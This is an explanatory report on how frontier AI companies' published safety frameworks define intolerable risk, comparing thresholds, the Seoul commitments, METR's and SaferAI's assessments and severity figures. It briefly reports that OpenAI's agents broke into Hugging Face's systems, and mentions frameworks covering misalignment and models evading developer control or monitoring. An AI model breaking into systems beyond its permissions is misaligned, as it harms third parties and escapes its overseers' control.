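# Defining Intolerable Risk in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: How Much Detail Companies Give and How Much Is Needed

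## What safety frameworks are and where the term "intolerable risk" comes from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. Before training such a model, developers cannot fully predict what it will be able to do. Some of the abilities that worry them most, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, could cause very large-scale harm. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits such severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

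An intolerable risk is a severe risk that a company says it will not accept unless it can adequately reduce the risk. Each company has to decide which risks qualify. The term comes from a pledge that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024, though the idea is a little older.

### Origins in 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this type in 2023. Under a responsible scaling policy, as defined in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections. It also states when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR meant these policies as a first step that safety-minded companies could take on their own, but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

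Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Its announcement credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said the most notable part of the policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

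Safety frameworks set rules before a dangerous model exists. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can safely learn from accidents, as aviation and nuclear power did in building up much of their safety practice. Some of the possible harms from AI are irreversible or global, and abilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. They add that competition pushes companies to move fast, and that if a company has written down the most risk it will accept, outsiders can at least see when it decides to accept more.

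### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on the existing frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

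The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments, of which the second, third and fourth matter most here. In the second, companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check how close their models are to these thresholds. In the third, they agree to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds. In the fourth, they agree to continue developing or deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

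The force of that last promise depends on words that the signatories never defined. The text gives no number of deaths, sum of money, probability or list of harms that would make a risk "severe", and no test for "adequately". Each company does its own assessment, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

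Some of the requirements on form are firmer. Companies must explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". So a company could set its thresholds almost anywhere, as long as someone could tell when a model had crossed them.

Supporters of the commitments wanted different things from them. In the UK government's announcement, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, hoped for international agreement on "red lines", while Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. The wording fits both views, which is probably part of why so many companies could sign it.

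Governments had planned to supply some of the missing content by defining thresholds of their own. At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU announced that they intended to do so before the French summit, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). In January 2025, weeks before the French summit, the Future Society and its partners were still asking the participants for concrete thresholds. Raman and colleagues found no common definition or scale for intolerable risk, so they wrote their own broad definition, which includes harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in a society's values. They fear that companies will focus on spectacular misuse and neglect damage that builds up across many ordinary deployments, such as large-scale discrimination. The worry is fair,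 but it is hard to set a threshold for such gradual damage because the crossing may not happen with any single model or on any single day.

### Who published, and who did not

Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty signatories. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, when METR compared the documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table uses METR's names for the documents and includes version numbers where METR gave them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

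| Company | Framework, as of December 2025 | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
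| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberoffence; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological; offensive cybersecurity |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code |
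| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberoffence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination at scale |

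The right-hand column shows how differently companies interpreted "severe". Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation, OpenAI does not, and most of the risks Cohere lists would not be catastrophes. METR found capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or halt, in nine of the twelve frameworks. Those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, so omitting capability thresholds does not by itself break their commitments.

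The count stopped growing early in 2025, since METR (2025) had already reached twelve in March. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, so most of those must have appeared in the weeks around the French summit.

According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the pledge, including all three Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that Shanghai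 AI Lab, a state-backed institute that had not signed, published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI.

Several of the documents in the table are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its v2.2 with v3.0 in February 2026 and had reached v3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority were still sometimes missing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

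### The four steps of a framework

The Seoul text uses the word "threshold" in two senses. In the second commitment, a threshold is the point at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards. In the fourth, it is the level below which a company must keep the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A single threshold can serve both purposes if it is defined in terms of risk. Most companies measure ability instead, which Raman and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for risk. One threshold is then not enough, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers lowers the risk from a model without changing the underlying model's ability.

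Companies therefore also need a safeguard threshold, which is the level of protection that must be shown to work once a model reaches a capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues describe the two thresholds as an if-then rule. If a model reaches the capability threshold, its protections must reach the safeguard threshold, and if they cannot, the company pauses. They call these the "key risk indicator" and "key control indicator" thresholds. The full sequence is the harm, the capability threshold, the safeguard threshold and the company's decision. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates these four steps in order.

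The first step is to identify the unacceptable harm. For Astra, it was severe harm through cyberattacks, one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks. To be exact, a company would state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as both a severity of harm and a probability.

The capability threshold comes next, and OpenAI has two in each area, High and Critical. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. To find out whether a model can do this, testers must draw out everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or further training. This is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Pacing model development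 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, reported early evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, the company concluded that it did.

That conclusion triggered the safeguard threshold. Under Version 2 of the framework, which METR quotes, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and suitable security during development. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Part of the protection is weight security, which guards the trained parameters against theft, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI has since started writing safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. It may rest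 on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the controls around it would hold, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

A framework's halting rule sets out when training, internal use or release must stop, and who decides. OpenAI judged that Astra could be released with stronger safeguards, but it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The same four steps can lead to release or to a halt, and in both cases OpenAI judged its own evidence.

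### Granularity and precision

The word "detailed" can refer to a framework's granularity or its precision, which are easy to confuse. Granularity is how finely the framework divides levels of risk and the duties attached to them. Precision is whether a reader can tell if a condition is met.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, in the version that METR quotes, is detailed. It sorts models into four levels of CBRN risk, from low to critical, and distinguishes between helping an expert and helping someone with a general science education. But the step from medium to high depends partly on whether the model gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat or a "meaningful uplift" towards a novel one. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Because these thresholds are qualitative, two honest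 evaluators could look at the same test results and put the model on different levels. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds deliberately, for their flexibility while the science is young.

xAI and Magic lean the other way and rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A score on a named test is precise, since anyone with the result can see which side of the line it falls on. A framework with one such line is also coarse: a model just over it and a model far beyond it face the same duties. And a precise measure can sit next to an imprecise duty. xAI describes its thresholds and metrics as ones that it "may utilize".

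A single threshold can be precise in one part and vague in another. In Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The framework leaves open how much assistance is "meaningful", but the 2021 baseline is exact and fixed. Some companies instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible, so their baseline moves each time a competitor releases something stronger.

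The Seoul footnote calls for precision. The duty to monitor how close a model is to a threshold also requires a little granularity, because a yes-or-no result cannot show that a model is getting close.

Setting a numerical limit is not enough, as a proposal from OpenAI's leaders shows. They want companies to agree on shared capability limits and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Although perplexity is an exact figure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step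 reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

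## How long and how detailed the published frameworks are

The twelve published frameworks total more than 100 pages, an average of more than eight each, according to Stelling and colleagues, who read and scored all of them. Some are longer than average. METR quotes from page 15 of Meta's framework and page 11 of Microsoft's, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has more than 17 pages.

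The number of risk areas and the number of levels within each area show how finely a framework divides risk better than its page count does, because page counts depend on layout and can include many pages of background or procedure. The table uses the newest versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The other rows describe the editions that METR compared in December 2025, and the rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may be out of date.

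| Company and version | Risk areas | Levels in each area |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | 3 | Two for chemical and biological weapons; one each for misaligned AI and automated research |
| OpenAI, Version 2 (April 2025) | 3 | Two: High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | 5 | One, except that misalignment has two |
| Magic (July 2024) | 4 | One, which Magic calls illustrative |
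| Naver | 2 | No capability thresholds |
| Meta | 2 | Three: moderate, high and critical |
| G42 | 2 | Four, numbered 1 to 4 |
| Cohere | 2 | No capability thresholds; harms rated from low to very high |
| Microsoft | 3 | Four: low, medium, high and critical |
| Amazon | 3 | One: critical |
| xAI (August 2025) | 2 | Benchmark scores in place of levels |
| Nvidia | 4 | No capability thresholds; a numerical risk score |

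The companies count risk levels differently. Microsoft has four levels for weapons, but the lowest covers models that add nothing to public information, so there are three thresholds between levels. OpenAI names only the levels that require action, High and Critical, which gives it two thresholds. Microsoft therefore has only one more threshold than OpenAI. Google DeepMind covers the most risk areas but sets a single threshold in most of them.

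Measurable quantities are much rarer than levels. Of Anthropic's four thresholds, only the one for automated research has a numerical test. A model meets this test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. OpenAI has a similar figure for AI self-improvement, based on how long it took to develop a new generation of models in 2024. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds.

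Any such table goes out of date quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI revises less often. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* dates from 15 April 2025, and the company was still using it in September 2026. Much of the framework's text goes back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

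### Separate documents for legal compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a second document, written to meet legal requirements. Anthropic added its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In v3.4 of its main policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused on its most central measures and will address further legal obligations elsewhere.

Because of this split, Anthropic's main policy defines harm less precisely than its compliance documents do. The main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Where a law such as California's SB 53 sets specific figures, Anthropic addresses them in its compliance documents, so a reader needs both to know what the company will not accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the main policy,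 then at v2.2, because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance framework.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. (Microsoft's main policy has the same name.) OpenAI's document explains how the company's practices line up with the Californian law and with the code of practice under the EU AI Act. It applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation and which OpenAI says includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements.

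Ratings based only on the main policies could therefore miss some of a company's more precise commitments. They also cover promises that a company may have left out of its legal document so that a regulator could not hold it to them. Neither company gives that as its reason, but both have an incentive to do this.

### METR's list of common elements

METR published its first comparison, which covered three policies, in August 2024. It now looks for nine elements in twelve frameworks and quotes the relevant passages without grading them.

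All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the document. All but Naver's cover weight security. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and nine address when or how often the company will test its models. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven discuss elicitation. A company could satisfy most of the elements that all twelve frameworks share without ever delaying a model.

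Companies also differ over what they would halt. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for stopping deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia do the reverse.

Adding up METR's entries by company gives a rough measure of coverage. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four.

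METR may list a framework as covering a topic even if the framework contains very little text on it. METR lists xAI among the companies that cover weight security, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR found text on the timing of tests in nine frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for it. So at least four of the companies METR listed had written almost nothing specific about when they would test.

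The two comparisons also differ on xAI's thresholds. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. They add that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability.

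### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

METR's list records whether each element is present. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to find out how fully companies had written each element. The criteria come from a 2025 risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI.

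The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers risk tolerance, capability thresholds, safeguard thresholds and the commitment to stop if safeguards fall short.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they keep working.
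- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns.

Each criterion has a checklist. For qualitative risk tolerance, for example, scorers looked for an explicit statement of the most risk the company would accept in each area. This could be a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage, or a described scenario.

Scores take one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it gives sparse detail. A structured approach with important gaps earns 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps earns 75%. Comprehensive treatment earns 90%, and exemplary treatment earns 100%. The values are closer together at the ends because the authors thought it important to separate a passing mention from none. Frameworks that say "we may consider" score lower than those that say "we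 will".

One researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria required 780 judgements. For each, the team published the score, the passages it relied on, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. This commentary runs to over 100,000 words, far more than the frameworks it discusses.

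The table sets their scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

| Company | METR elements | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (v2.2) | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
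| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
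| Best of peers | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. Half of the overall score comes from treatment and governance, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which company defines intolerable risk best. The analysis scores are more relevant. OpenAI and Meta lead with 28% and 27%, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 21%. Anthropic ranks first overall because of its safeguards and, above all, its governance.

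The last row shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything, since at least one competitor has already accepted each of these commitments. The figure is probably a little high, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select scores that were too generous.

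The best-of-peers score is highest for governance (75%), where AI companies can borrow from older industries, and lowest for analysis (39%). Even a framework that combined every company's best work would still be weak on thresholds and tolerances, which set how much risk is too much.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding them to account. Vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

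### What the scores leave out

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company can score well without following its framework, or badly because it describes careful internal practices in too little detail. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly.

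The scores also do not measure whether a written commitment is a good one. A company can earn high marks for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The level of a threshold matters at least as much as the clarity of its wording. A company can also promise an outside audit but choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so its scores are more useful for comparing companies, or successive versions of one framework, than as absolute grades. Anthropic's score of 34%, for example, does not mean that it has done a third of what could reasonably be expected of it today.

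The scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Careful readers could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Because the team discussed its scores until they largely agreed, the published figures don't show how far apart two independent scorers would have been. Small gaps, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind or Anthropic's over OpenAI, should not carry much weight.

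SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which finished third, and the study discloses this in a footnote. G42 also received one of the study's highest marks, 90% for describing the level of security its models need. These results may be fair, since people who know the criteria can be expected to write a document that meets them, but SaferAI's involvement is still a conflict of interest. Sceptical readers can check the marks against the published reasoning.

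The study covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic has since replaced with a differently structured policy, so the 34% figure does not measure v3.4. SaferAI's own 2024 ratings are not a good baseline either, because they also drew on research papers and system cards.

### Why other ratings disagree

The SaferAI study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety more broadly, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

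Much of the disagreement comes from what each rating counts. Stelling and colleagues look only at commitments in the framework, where Meta is more explicit than Google DeepMind about how a model could lead to harm and what it will monitor after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also give credit for work such as safety research and model cards. A company can be good at safety research and still avoid firm promises, so both rankings could be right about what they measure.

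In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credited its commitments to third-party audits. Overall, it still judged that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because some lack independent audits.

### An earlier rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a different way to judge frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published a framework. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), and 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

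| Group | Criterion | What graders ask |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would following the framework keep risk at an acceptable level? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for new risks and for safeguards that fail? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company realistically do what it promises? |
| Adherence | Compliance | Will staff carry out the commitments, and does anyone check? |
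| Adherence | Empowerment | Do those staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Is the framework clear, complete and well reasoned? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outside experts review the framework and audit its use? |

The rubric covers detail mostly under transparency. Commitments should be as short as possible, but complete enough for a third party to put the framework into practice independently. A company could meet both requirements by cutting everything except its rules and the reasons for them.

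The paper suggests three ways to apply the rubric. Independent experts, ideally more than twenty, could fill in a survey. Experts could instead take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade the frameworks, discuss one another's anonymised reasons and then revise their grades if they wish. A company could also commission auditors and give them access to confidential information and key staff. The paper favours no single method. Surveys are cheap but lack depth, while an audit depends on the company's cooperation.

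The paper illustrates its rubric with five hypothetical frameworks and does not grade any real ones. It also lists the rubric's weaknesses: ideas such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, few people have the expertise to judge them, and the criteria don't include sample commitments that a company could copy.

SaferAI's 65 criteria are a response to this kind of vagueness, and Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores well on them to score well on broader rubrics too. That seems too optimistic, because credibility depends on whether the company has chosen the right thresholds, which the SaferAI scores do not assess. On feasibility, the two methods could even give opposite results. An ambitious promise that a company has no means of keeping would earn high marks from SaferAI for firmness, but low marks from a grader who asked whether the technology to keep it exists.

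They also differ on whether to publish a single grade. Alaga and his co-authors advise against it, since an A on five criteria would not make up for an F on credibility and robustness. If graders want one number, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups, so that a low score in one lowers the total sharply. Taking the geometric mean of SaferAI's four dimension scores, which applies the same idea, moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic at the top, 33% to 32%, because OpenAI's scores are more even.

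### Whether longer frameworks are more specific

A first test of whether broader frameworks are also more specific is to compare how many of METR's nine elements each company covers with its overall score from SaferAI. Across the twelve companies, the correlation is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the link could be weak or very strong. It also comes largely from the lowest-scoring companies, whose frameworks lose marks for leaving out whole elements. Among the six companies that cover all nine elements, overall scores still range from 18% to 34%.

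A link between length and score would be harder to interpret. With twelve frameworks, the correlation between word count and score would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a significant correlation would prove little, because SaferAI's scale gives higher scores for "substantial detail", which takes more words. The twelve frameworks are also not independent, since later companies could copy from earlier frameworks. The lengths that can be checked do not suggest a strong effect. Meta's, Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are all at least ten pages long, and all scored within three points of the median.

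Length helps when a company has many separate measures to describe, but a threshold or a deadline can be exact in a single sentence. Amazon describes its security infrastructure in nearly three pages, including the names of its encryption standards. It earned 74% for its security measures, the highest mark of the twelve, but 18% overall. Naver earned 90% for the timing of its tests with a short promise to run them every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Its framework scored 10% overall.

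Anthropic's current policy is long, but it is precise about some things and loose about others. Much of it concerns procedure, where Anthropic makes exact commitments that an outsider with the right access could check. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It will share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. When it needs an outside review, the reviewers will receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment.

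Anthropic's table of capability thresholds takes up about five pages, but most of it is qualitative. For example, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards will be enough when one has. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

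## Stating how much harm is too much

A complete risk tolerance has five parts. It states the type of harm (such as deaths from a biological attack), its severity, the highest probability the company will accept, and the period over which that probability applies. It also states whether the limit covers a single model, everything one company runs, or the whole industry. For example, a company might commit to a yearly chance of less than one in 10,000 that its models together contribute to an attack killing 1,000 or more people.

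Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, even if it never writes down a tolerance, but that outsiders struggle to examine that choice when the tolerance is unwritten. The published definitions all name types of harm, and some give a severity, but they rarely include more detail.

### Severity figures

xAI once had one of the clearest figures. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Four months later, the company dropped its own number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) uses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 instead and quotes it in a footnote. The edition that took effect on 30 June 2026,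 xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains neither figure and puts no other number in their place.

California's definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Harm that builds up across thousands of small events therefore falls outside the definition, however large the total.

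OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. It gives no reason in the definition for choosing thousands of people rather than hundreds.

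OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document from May 2026, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would count as severe under this document, but would not meet the main policy's figure for deaths and injuries unless it also gravely injured many more. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

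Meta describes outcomes instead of setting a number of deaths. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's earlier policy on 8 April 2026, when Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework lists eight catastrophic outcomes: three in cybersecurity, three in chemical and biological weapons and two in loss of control. One of the cybersecurity outcomes is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, leading to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Part of this is measurable, because the flaws must be ones that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find, but Meta does not say how many casualties are "large-scale".

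For loss of control, Meta lists two outcomes, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Both are failures of oversight rather than the harms that might follow. Meta argues that many of those harms may not be foreseeable, and assumes that a catastrophe would eventually occur if a system outside human control stopped performing as intended. Meta therefore does not have to estimate how many people would die, and its tolerance for this risk concerns the state of its own controls, which it can at least observe.

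The critical capability levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Version 3.1, refer to harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for models that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The level descriptions in both tiers give no number of deaths or sum of money.

| Document | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Replaced |
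| xAI, December 2025 | California's definition | Replaced |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | Newest of the three |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework Version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | In use in September 2026; OpenAI is rewriting it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Published May 2026 |
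| Meta, Version 2 | Eight named outcomes, without a number of casualties | Published April 2026 |
| Google, Version 3.1 | "Severe" and "significant" harm, without figures in the capability levels | Published April 2026 |
| Anthropic, v3.4 | "Catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples | Published July 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Law |

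OpenAI's main policy sets a threshold for deaths dozens of times higher than California's, and a threshold for financial damage hundreds of times higher. That does not make the policy dozens of times more permissive, because a company that accepts almost no chance of reaching a high threshold could be stricter than one that accepts a large chance of reaching a low one.

### Why a severity figure needs a probability

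If an event would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected number of deaths is 10 a year (1,000 × 1%). If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 0.001. These risks differ by a factor of 10,000, but a company that had written down only "1,000 deaths" could accept either and still keep its commitment.

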